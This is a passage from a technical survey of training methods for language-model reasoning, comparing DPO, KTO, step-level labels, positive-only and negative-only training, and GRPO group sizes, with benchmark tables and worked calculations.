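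The researchers kept at most one passing and one failing program per problem and used this pool to train models with DPO, KTO and STEP-KTODER. KTO used only the outcome labels but, unlike DPO, could include programs without a counterpart. The pool for each model contained between 6,379 and 6,573 generated programs for 5,018 problems. If every problem supplied at least one program, only about 1,400 to 1,600 supplied a pair, so DPO could use less than half of the programs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

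| Model and training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 68.9 | 60.4 | 66.4 | 55.6 | 24.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| DPO | 69.5 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 56.3 | 24.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| KTO | 70.1 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 54.2 | 24.5 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| STEP-KTODER | 70.1 | 61.6 | 65.6 | 54.8 | 24.8 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 86.0 | 79.9 | 74.1 | 61.9 | 35.6 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
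| DPO | 85.4 | 81.1 | 74.1 | 63.0 | 36.0 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| KTO | 87.8 | 83.5 | 74.1 | 62.4 | 36.7 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| STEP-KTODER | 87.8 | 83.5 | 74.6 | 63.0 | 36.7 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 79.9 | 71.3 | 74.6 | 64.0 | 34.2 | 10.8 | 12.7 |
| DPO | 79.9 | 72.6 | 74.9 | 64.3 | 34.7 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| KTO | 79.3 | 72.6 | 74.9 | 64.0 | 34.7 | 12.2 | 12.7 |
| STEP-KTODER | 79.9 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 64.8 | 34.7 | 12.8 | 13.1 |

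Outcome-only DPO and KTO perform almost equally well. KTO is ahead in seven of the 21 comparisons, DPO in six, and they tie in eight. KTO's average is 0.4 points lower than DPO's on the smallest model, 0.8 points higher on the 3-billion-parameter model and the same on DeepSeek. The largest gap in any comparison is 2.4 points. KTO had more data and twice DPO's learning rate, so the results don't isolate the effect of the loss, but they show none of the large gaps seen in the Eurus experiments.

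The paper stresses STEP-KTODER's relative gains over KTO, which reach 11.5 per cent on BigCodeBench Hard. The scores are consistent with a test of 148 problems, in which case that gain comes from solving ten problems instead of nine. The gains for the other two models are two problems and one. On LiveCodeBench, where the scores are consistent with 268 problems, the gains for the three models are one, three and one. The gains do seem repeatable for the 3-billion-parameter model, because STEP-KTODER beat KTO on both tests in all three training runs with different random seeds.

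The method's formula penalises every function in a failing program, although the paper describes it as penalising only the faulty one. The step loss divides by the number of functions, so with three functions and the paper's settings, each function starts with an outcome coefficient of 0.025 and a step coefficient of 0.008. In a failing program, training therefore pushes a sound function down with a coefficient of 0.017, about half as strongly as the 0.033 for a faulty one.

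Some programs pass the dataset's tests even though one of their functions fails its own tests, much like the response that reaches 408 through two errors that cancel. The 3-billion-parameter model's training data contain 1,397 such conflicts. When the researchers ignored the step labels in these cases, the score on BigCodeBench Hard fell back to KTO's 11.5 per cent. The lost advantage is only two problems, but it makes sense that it would come from these cases, because they are where a step label disagrees with the outcome label.

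### The cost of a second continuation and of a judge

A step pair needs a second continuation from the same point, and the less often the model recovers from there, the more samples it takes to find one. The version of Step-DPO in *Step-KTO* dropped problems that the model couldn't solve within eight attempts.

Step labels need no new text, but the judge has to assess every step, whereas for Step-DPO the judge can stop at the first error. Steps after an error are also harder to judge in principle, because the judge has to decide whether 340 + 58 = 398 counts as right when the 58 is wrong.

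Sampling can replace the judge but requires many completions. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) bases its step labels on at least eight completions from each step, or at least 80 for a ten-step response. *Full-Step-DPO* found that this sampling may be unnecessary. Copying the final label to every step took 8.5 GPU-hours, and sampling extra continuations changed the resulting scorer's accuracy by only about 1 point. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a third approach, CausalFlow, for agents. It changes individual steps to find the one that caused a failure, then pairs that step with a corrected version.

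For code, preparing the data for the 3-billion-parameter model took about 78 GPU-hours. Splitting the solutions and writing the tests took 67 of those, and developers can reuse that work for other models. Limited coverage is a larger drawback than the computing time. TACO, one of the two source collections, has 25,443 problems, but only 2,559 had a solution that the researchers could split into functions and verify, and none of those were from TACO's two hardest categories.

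### When the step labels are wrong

The STEP-KTODER researchers tested this by replacing the unit tests with a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, which judged the functions by reading the code and the tests without running them. It agreed with the test results on 94.1 per cent of failing functions but only 52.2 per cent of passing ones. The training data had about 2.5 passing functions for every failing one, so at those rates more than half of the functions the model labelled "bad" would pass the tests.

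| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | HumanEval | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, no step labels | 87.8 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Step labels from unit tests | 87.8 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Step labels from GPT-5.4 mini | 86.0 | 9.5 | 11.2 |

On these three tests, training with the unreliable labels gave worse results than training without them. The drop below KTO on BigCodeBench Hard is only three problems, and on MBPP+ the model's labels gave slightly better results than labels from the unit tests. Still, the result is a reason for caution in mathematics, where both Step-KTO and Step-DPO relied on language models to find errors.

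Unit tests can also give wrong results. In one case, the only test for a function for matching shoes used an empty list, so a wrong function passed. The outcome label still marked the program as a failure. Such errors may be why training on step labels alone did worse than plain KTO on the two hardest benchmarks, where it scored 10.0 per cent on BigCodeBench Hard and 11.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench.

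Step pairs should tolerate some of these errors better, although this is inferred from how Lai and colleagues built them, not from an experiment. If the judge wrongly rejects a sound step, the chosen step is probably also sound, so training favours one sound step over another. An unpaired label would make the sound step less likely without favouring an alternative. If the judge misses the first error and stops at a later one, the steps kept as correct contain a mistake. Few continuations from those steps will reach the right answer, so the pair will usually be left out of the dataset.

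## What the right and the wrong responses each contribute

Most of the methods so far make good responses more likely and bad ones less likely in the same training run, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show which change produced it. Researchers have tested the two separately by training one copy of a model only on its right responses and another only on its wrong ones. How the two copies compare depends on how many attempts they get at each test problem.

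### One attempt or many

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, averaged over a test set. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. A model solves a problem with pass rate p at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem with a pass rate of 1 per cent adds almost nothing to pass@1, but it has a 92 per cent chance of counting towards pass@256.

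Drawing exactly k responses gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the c right ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. With two right responses out of eight, pass@4 is 1 − 15 ÷ 70, or 79 per cent.

The next table shows how training on a right or a wrong response changes the probabilities of four possible responses to 17 × 24. Two of the responses round 24 up to 25 and then subtract. As in the earlier example, each response is a single token with its own score. One column shows the probabilities after a training step of size 1 that raises the most common right response, and the other shows them after a step that lowers the most common wrong one.

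| Response | Before | First response raised | Third response lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 + 68 = 408 (right) | 30.0% | 55.5% | 43.6% |
| 425 − 17 = 408 (right) | 10.0% | 8.3% | 11.9% |
| 340 + 58 = 398 (wrong) | 50.0% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| 425 − 7 = 418 (wrong) | 10.0% | 8.3% | 11.9% |

Raising the probability of one right response lowers the probability of every other response, including the other right one. Lowering the probability of a wrong response raises the probability of all the others and keeps them roughly in proportion, although the first response goes from 3 to 3.7 times as likely as the second.

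Now suppose there is a second problem that the model can solve only by rounding up, and that it solves this problem as often as it writes the second response above. Averaged over the two problems, the scores are:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 91% |
| First response raised | 36% | 88% |
| Third response lowered | 34% | 93% |

The positive step is better for a single attempt but worse for sixteen, because it made the model less likely to use the only approach that works on the second problem.

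### Training on one half at a time

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, ran this comparison on real models. They used the 7,500 training problems in MATH, and in each round the current model generated eight new responses per problem. The positive-only run trained on the right responses and the negative-only run on the wrong ones. PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods, used both. The table gives percentage scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 256 attempts per test problem.

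| Training | MATH @1 | MATH @8 | MATH @256 | AIME 2025 @1 | AIME 2025 @256 | AMC 2023 @1 | AMC 2023 @256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Positive only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

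Negative-only training raised MATH accuracy by 12.5 points, although the model never trained on a right response. With a single attempt per problem, it also scored higher than positive-only training. At 256 attempts, the positive-only model scored 5.7 points lower on MATH than the untrained model, a loss of about 285 of the 5,000 test problems, which is too large to be chance. The AIME result is much weaker evidence, because the scores of 53.3 and 46.7 per cent differ by only two problems, 16 against 14 out of 30.

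With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained only on wrong responses does no better on MATH than the untrained model. So the training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and there is little sign that it helped the model solve new ones.

A second experiment used Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning mode switched off. After negative-only training, it scored 94.0 per cent on MATH in one attempt, close to the 94.5 per cent that the same model scores with the mode switched on. GRPO reached 93.9 per cent. Positive-only training didn't improve the model, and it made pass@k clearly worse on MATH and AMC. The model already had better reasoning habits than the ones it usually used, and positive-only training kept them out of use by reinforcing the usual ones.

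The GRPO and PPO runs included a KL penalty, but the runs that used only right or only wrong responses did not. This makes the comparison with GRPO and PPO less controlled than the comparison between right-only and wrong-only training.

### Why the two halves differ at all

Zhu and colleagues define positive-only training as raising the total probability of right responses, and negative-only training as lowering the total probability of wrong ones. These two totals add up to 1, so the two aims are the same. The two training steps are also identical when averaged over every response the model might draw. This follows from the formulas, though the paper doesn't discuss it. The two methods can give different results only because of the particular responses drawn, the size and number of the steps, and details of the loss such as limits on how far one update can go.

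Which responses happen to be sampled matters most once the model has mastered a problem. Training only on wrong responses then stops, because the model no longer produces any. Training only on right responses continues to strengthen whichever ones are sampled, and over many rounds chance can let one of them crowd out the rest.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives evidence for this account from training on both right and wrong responses. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 passes. After the early passes, the model kept getting more reliable on the training problems, but its accuracy on new problems stopped rising. The paper's explanation is that the later updates narrowed the model's right solutions to fewer and fewer variants.

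### Tests on other models

Zhu and colleagues studied only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three starting models with a different set of training problems. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for the runs that trained on both right and wrong responses.

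| Starting model | Right responses only | Wrong responses only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improves, but less than with both | Improves, but less than with both |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Learns to guess the final answer without reasoning | No steady progress, then garbled text |

The original finding therefore holds on the original model but not on the other two. Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the negative-only run only matched DAPO at 32 attempts. Part of the finding did carry over to the distilled model, where negative-only training scored lower than positive-only training on the training problems but higher on new ones.

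The two studies also differed in how many updates they made from each round of responses. Judging by their batch sizes, Zhu and colleagues made four and Tang and colleagues made sixteen. Later updates in a round train the model on responses from a slightly older version of itself, so an unstable method is probably more likely to fail in Tang and colleagues' set-up.

Positive-only training can fail quickly in small models. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters collapsed to very short, useless outputs within 20 steps of positive-only training. Models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters avoided the collapse, but their scores stagnated and their responses gradually shortened. On Countdown, a number puzzle, models trained this way gave final answers with no reasoning. Qwen3-8B-Base ended up doing the same. A lucky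 guess earns the same reward as a worked solution, and positive-only training doesn't penalize the many wrong guesses.

Giving right and wrong responses unequal weight seems safer than dropping either. Zhu and colleagues gave right responses a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. This matched PPO's 76.6 per cent on MATH in one attempt and stayed within 0.2 points of the untrained model in 256 attempts. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the same method beat DAPO on all three starting models, by 0.8 to 1.2 points averaged over five tests. When they varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, half weight for right responses worked best of the ratios they tried. More weight on right responses sped up learning on the training problems but made the outputs shorter and less varied.

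### How negative-only training breaks down

Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy declines noticeably after hundreds of negative-only updates, but not in the version with a small positive weight. Their analysis makes the decline somewhat surprising. Their penalty lowers the score of a token with probability p in proportion to p × (1 − p). The score of a token that the model is almost sure of, such as the comma in a standard phrase, therefore hardly changes even if the token occurs in a wrong response.

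This protection is only partial. Small pushes can add up over hundreds of updates, and nothing in the negative half restores the probability of the sound tokens. According to Tang and colleagues, the text becomes garbled because each step moves probability from likely tokens to others, and eventually some of it reaches tokens that make no sense. Large training runs also use one program to generate responses and another to update the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. Tang and colleagues found that training on wrong responses widened this mismatch, and that giving those responses more weight widened it further.

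Other researchers point to the text that right and wrong responses share. *ResRL* (2026) notes that putting extra weight on the negative half damages these shared tokens more, so it removes from each penalty the part that points in the same direction as the right responses. *AGPO* (2026) instead attributes the problem to noise. It argues that wrong responses alone provide no baseline for comparison, so single-attempt accuracy improves slowly and training may become unstable.

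The form of the penalty matters a great deal. An older method, unlikelihood training, usually uses the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This loss grows without limit as p approaches 1. When p is 0.99, it pushes the token's score down with a strength of 0.99, compared with about 0.01 for the penalty that Zhu and colleagues analysed. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the result as exploding losses and a model that unlearns basics such as punctuation.

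*Nautile-370M* (2026), a report on a very small model, describes a run on both right and wrong responses in which standard GRPO made the model's reasoning worse. The model solved 28 per cent of GSM8K problems, and the report attributes the damage to the 72 per cent of wrong responses overwhelming the right ones. That can't be the full explanation, because GRPO's scaling gives right and wrong responses equal total weight within each group. A more convincing explanation, also in the report, is that most of the wrong responses contained sound reasoning but got a fact or a piece of arithmetic wrong, so training penalised a lot of good reasoning.

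### Wrong responses cut at the first bad step

An earlier study found that wrong responses help only if the training method can identify which part of them is wrong. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH and solve them. They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on these solutions with SFT, then compared ways of adding each trained model's own responses.

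Adding a model's own right responses to its training data helped as much as doubling the number of invented problems, partly because its own wording was easier to learn than that of GPT-4 or Gemini. Even with one solution per problem, training the model on its own solutions beat training it on theirs by more than a point.

But when the researchers trained on right responses alone and kept adding solutions to the same set of problems, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell. They suspected the cause was pointless or mistaken steps in solutions that still reached the right answer. In one example, a girl has half of the $100 she needs for a wallet, and the model's solution multiplies 100 by 2, then divides 100 by 2. The verifier accepts the solution, so SFT trains the model to repeat the unnecessary step. To test this explanation, the researchers inserted more such steps into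 right solutions. A model trained on these solutions did worse than one that had never trained on its own responses.

They built the wrong responses as follows:

1. The model attempted each problem until the researchers had eight responses with a wrong final answer.
2. For each step of a wrong response, they sampled continuations and estimated the chance that at least one of five would reach the right answer.
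3. They cut the response at the first step where this chance was lowest. The cut response became the rejected one, and a complete right solution became the chosen one.

DPO on these pairs did as well as SFT would have with eight times as many synthetic problems. DPO on ordinary pairs of whole right and wrong responses did not improve on SFT, and tuning β did not fully prevent a decline. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to poor credit assignment, since poorly constructed pairs penalise sound steps and reward unnecessary ones. Training on the cut pairs also helped undo the damage from the inserted steps, raising accuracy by more than 6 points.

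The eightfold figure refers to the amount of data, and the gain in accuracy is much smaller. In the paper's fitted curves, the error rate falls with the number of invented problems D roughly as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH. Eight times as much data means about 27 per cent fewer errors on GSM8K and 10 per cent fewer on MATH, so a model that got half of the MATH problems wrong would get 45 per cent wrong. The eightfold figure doesn't include the computing time for sampling continuations from every step.

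The result also does not isolate the effect of the wrong responses, because every pair included a right one. In another experiment on MATH, the researchers cut right responses the same way, at their weakest step, and used them as additional rejected responses, and accuracy improved again. Apparently, a bad step made a response useful as a bad example, whether or not the final answer was right.

The starting model also mattered. On a toy task of finding a path through a star-shaped network, the method helped models whose SFT ended early or at the best point. It did not help a model trained long enough to memorise the data, because that model no longer made the mistakes that would reveal the faulty step.

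### A limit on the rejected response

DPO trains on both the preferred and the rejected response, but the rejected one can have most of the influence on training. *Rethinking DPO* traces this to the logarithm in its loss. The loss changes with the rejected response's probability at a rate proportional to 1 ÷ that probability, so the push towards zero gets stronger as the response becomes less likely.

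The proposed fix, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

λ × (probability under the trained model) + (1 − λ) × (probability under the reference model)

With λ = 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half of the response's original probability. Suppressing the rejected response can therefore add at most log 2, or 0.69, to the difference in log-probabilities, and any further increase has to come from making the chosen response more likely. The paper proves that for a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least half of its original probability as long as the loss falls at every step.

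In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the UltraInteract reasoning pairs and tested it on GSM8K. Bounded-DPO scored 29.95 per cent, DPO-Positive 29.04, DPO 27.45, and DPO with an imitation term 26.91. Bounded-DPO's lead over DPO is suggestive at best, since it amounts to about 33 problems and each method was run only once. DPO with the imitation term scored lowest here, although the term had helped a much larger model in experiments by Pang and colleagues.

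### Why studies credit different halves

Pan and colleagues found that the chosen response matters most in DPO, while Zhu and colleagues got most of their gain from wrong responses. Three differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict.

What the right and wrong responses contribute depends partly on who wrote them. A right response from a stronger model can contain a method that the student doesn't know, which the student can't learn from wrong responses. A right response that the student wrote itself contains nothing new to it, but its own wrong responses show which mistakes it makes. Wrong responses also vary in quality. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn more from near misses than from random errors, and its own method trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

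The strength of the starting model matters because negative training only makes wrong responses less likely, so the model must already be able to produce right ones. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve 96.9 per cent of the MATH test problems within 256 attempts, so for nearly all of them there was a right response that could become more likely as wrong ones became less so. Suppose training removes a wrong response that has a quarter of the probability, and the probabilities of all other responses grow in proportion. A pass rate of 50 per cent then rises to 67 per cent, but a pass rate of 1 per cent rises only to 1.3 per cent.

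The third difference is whether the model keeps drawing new responses during training. When it does, the negative half acts on the model's current mistakes and stops when they disappear. In a fixed dataset, a rejected response stays in the data after the model has stopped writing anything like it, and further training on it mostly disturbs the model's probabilities for other text. If another model wrote the response, it may also contain many tokens that the protection for confident tokens doesn't cover. This is probably why training on wrong responses has worked better in reinforcement learning than in offline DPO.

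One half of the data can also be preferable because its labels are more reliable. Many simple checks can prove a response wrong but can't prove it right. For example, a program that fails a unit test is wrong, but one that passes an incomplete set of tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, treat responses that pass such checks as unlabelled and train only on those that fail. They make each update smaller when few responses in the group pass, because the model then has the fewest good alternatives. They report higher pass@k than competing methods on code, logic and mathematics when no complete verifier is available.

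## Reinforcement learning from several responses to one problem

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common method of reinforcement learning with a verifier, samples several responses to the same problem and compares them. This comparison is an average over pairs of responses, although the verifier marks each response separately and nobody builds a paired dataset.

### From a group of responses to one update

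*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper form of PPO. PPO needs a value model, a second network that is typically about as large as the model in training, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of a group of responses instead. With a verifier, it handles each problem as follows:

1. The current model writes n responses.
2. The verifier gives each right response a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0.
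3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, or spread. This gives the response's advantage.
5. Training raises the log-probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose 2 of 8 responses are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right response gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages of the two right responses add up to +3.46 and those of the six wrong ones to −3.46, so the total is zero.

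GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it has the same credit-assignment problem as any method that labels whole responses. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps.

### The pairs inside a group

The link to pairs is easiest to see without the division by the spread. If k of the n responses are right, each right response has a weight of 1 − k/n and each wrong one a weight of −k/n. Adding up the weighted gradients gives

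k(n − k)/n × (average gradient of the right responses − average gradient of the wrong ones)

A group of n responses, k of them right, contains k(n − k) pairs of a right and a wrong response. Averaging the difference in gradients over all these pairs gives the same result as subtracting the average gradient of the wrong responses from that of the right ones. With 2 right responses among 8, there are 12 pairs, and each pair's difference has a weight of 1/8, for a total weight of 1.5.

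Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the version with scaling in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. GRPO averages over the group, which divides the weight by n again and gives k(n − k)/n², the square of the spread. Dividing this by the spread leaves the spread itself. The table shows this for groups of eight.

| Right responses | Pairs | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Weight with scaling | Weight without scaling |
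|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 12 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Scaling therefore shifts weight towards very easy and very hard problems. With scaling, a group with one right response gets 66 per cent of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with 44 per cent without it. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that scaling raises the share of the training signal that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out the scaling. Bay and Yearick found that it stalled on the hardest problems while GRPO made progress, but they tested this on simulated problems with one adjustable number each, not on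 a language model.

The first DPO step on the same 12 pairs would follow the same sum of differences. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with right/wrong rewards and no clipping, GRPO and DPO combine the same pairwise differences and differ only in the positive weights they give them. DPO reduces a pair's weight as its margin over the reference model grows. GRPO's weight depends on how many responses in the group are right, so a problem stops contributing to the update once the model always solves it, however far the model has moved from the reference.

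Subtracting the mean also removes anything that depends only on the problem, as subtraction does in DPO. In practice, GRPO matches DPO less exactly. The original GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. If a right response has 100 tokens and a wrong one has 200, the upward push on each token in a shared opening is twice the downward push, whereas in DPO the two would cancel. GRPO also clips its updates, which limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. Li, Lan and Qi (2026) show in *When Right Meets Wrong* that the sum over pairs still holds under clipping, with clipped probability ratios in place of gradients.

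Li and colleagues also tried to make the comparison more explicit. During training, they put the group's wrong responses into the prompt when they scored a right one, and the right responses when they scored a wrong one. This raised the scores of Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini on mathematics tests by 0.3 to 1.9 points, which suggests that plain GRPO already provides most of the benefit of the comparison.

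Drawing responses from the current model also gives some protection against displacement. Bay and Yearick restate a standard result that the mean-centred update follows the gradient of the pass rate when averaged over the groups the model might draw. A small enough step along that gradient raises the total probability of correct responses to the problem, even if a particular correct response becomes less likely. DPO has no such guarantee on pairs from another model, where the lost probability can go to wrong responses outside the data.

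### Groups with only one outcome

If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, the group has no right-wrong pair, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The probability of this is one minus the probability, calculated earlier, that a team can build a pair. Bay and Yearick put it at 44 per cent for groups of eight on Big-Math.

A fixed group size therefore suits few problems well. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates this with two problems and a group of eight responses. The model solves the first problem on its second attempt, so most of the eight responses are unnecessary. It solves the second only on its tenth attempt, so eight responses yield nothing. Bay and Yearick calculate how large a group must be for its average update to reach 95 per cent of the size it would have in a very large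 group. This takes 11 responses at a pass rate of 50 per cent and 69 at a pass rate of 5 per cent. At the lower pass rate, the average update from a group of eight is only 54 per cent of the size it would have in a very large group.

*DAPO* (2025) handles one-outcome groups through dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose responses are all right or all wrong and samples more problems until the batch is full. If 44 per cent of groups had one outcome, filling a batch of 512 problems would require sampling about 914. *DAPO* also reports that problems with only right responses became steadily more common during training.

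The DAPO paper trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B with 16 responses per problem and added its changes to GRPO one at a time. Plain GRPO scored 30 per cent on AIME 2024, four other changes raised this to 42, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50. This was the largest gain, but it amounts to 2.4 problems out of 30 and might have differed if dynamic sampling had been added first. According to the paper, training with dynamic sampling reached the same score sooner because it needed fewer steps. The extra sampling did not slow training much, since the longest responses largely determine how long each round takes.

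*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports the opposite. With groups of eight, dynamic sampling used much more compute and did not improve accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the method may remove all the correct responses to a problem, leaving only worse ones to compare. But DAPO's rule removes whole groups, not single responses, so the experiment may have tested a different procedure.

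*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises another criticism, that DAPO's filter confines training to problems of medium difficulty. Plain GRPO has the same limitation, since the groups that DAPO discards would have contributed nothing. The filter only replaces them with groups from other problems that the model sometimes solves. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of responses by problem, so that hard problems have a better chance of producing a correct one. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but gives extra weight to rare correct responses on hard problems.

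### Baselines from outside the group

A group with one outcome contributes nothing only because the baseline, the number that training subtracts from each reward, is the group's own mean. With another baseline b, the summed update is

k × (1 − b) × (average right gradient) − (n − k) × b × (average wrong gradient)

If b is 0.5 for every problem and all eight responses are wrong, the right-hand term has a weight of 4, so training lowers the probability of all eight. In this case, single labels work without a correct response to pair with the wrong ones. A fixed b resembles the thresholds in KTO and BCO, which also apply across many problems.

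Any baseline b that doesn't depend on the response moves the model in the same direction when averaged over many groups, because the gradients of a model's own responses average to zero. The choice of baseline affects how noisy each step is. With 2 right responses among 8 and b = 0.5, the right responses have a total weight of 1 and the wrong ones a total weight of 3, so whatever the responses have in common no longer cancels, and that step pushes it down.

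PPO's value model lies between these cases. It learns from all problems but can predict a different pass rate for each. If it correctly predicts 1 per cent, each wrong response gets a push of only 0.01, so eight failures on a very hard problem have little effect. An all-wrong group has a large effect only if the baseline is too high for that problem, or if the method uses no baseline, as in negative-only training. A large push isn't necessarily useful, since it can move probability to another wrong response.

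### Groups of two

If GRPO works by comparing responses, two per problem may be enough. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this. If only one response is right, it gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, while two right or two wrong responses all get zero. Each useful group is therefore one right and one wrong response from the current model, which makes the method close to DPO on newly generated pairs.

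The usual argument for large groups is that they estimate the pass rate more accurately. Wu and colleagues argue that the subtraction matters for another reason, which is that it cancels noise. The gradients of a right and a wrong response from the same model to the same problem tend to be correlated. If the two gradients vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the difference = 2 × (1 − ρ) × variance of one gradient

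The difference is therefore less noisy than the right response's gradient alone if ρ is above 0.5. Similar responses help here, although they can cause displacement in DPO.

The researchers trained three models with groups of 2 and 16 responses, using MATH or a subset of the DAPO problems. Each figure in the table is the average of the published scores on five mathematics tests, and each published score is an average over 32 attempts.

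| Model and training problems | Before | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours, groups of 2 | Hours, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DS-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen-1.5B, DAPO subset | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-7B, DAPO subset | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

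Wu and colleagues report that groups of two kept 98.1 per cent of the performance with 12.5 per cent of the responses and 21 per cent of the training time. The first figure overstates the result because it includes what the models could do before training. Groups of two kept about 94 per cent of the improvement from training, which is still very good for an eighth of the responses.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size, because using groups of two also cancels the effect of dividing advantages by the spread of the rewards. In a group of two, a right response has an advantage of 1 if the other response is wrong and 0 otherwise, so its average advantage on a problem with pass rate p is 1 − p. A large group would give it the same advantage without the division. Wu and colleagues prove this but leave open whether the division is useful.

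They also argue that training with small groups doesn't neglect hard problems. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, eight visits to a problem with two responses each have a 15 per cent chance of producing a pair of one correct and one incorrect response, the same as one visit with 16 responses. But this assumes the same total number of responses, and in the main experiment training with groups of two used an eighth as many. In a longer run on MATH, groups of two with DAPO-style resampling scored higher than groups of 16 in less time.

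Other experiments show some benefit from larger groups. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K with groups of 2, 4 and 8, and the model learned faster with larger groups. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. Groups of 32 gave the lowest test loss for a given number of distinct training samples. When total computation was held equal, small groups did better if that total was low and large groups did better if it was high. These results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, whose groups of two saved a lot of computation with a small loss in accuracy.

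### Stored pairs and fresh responses

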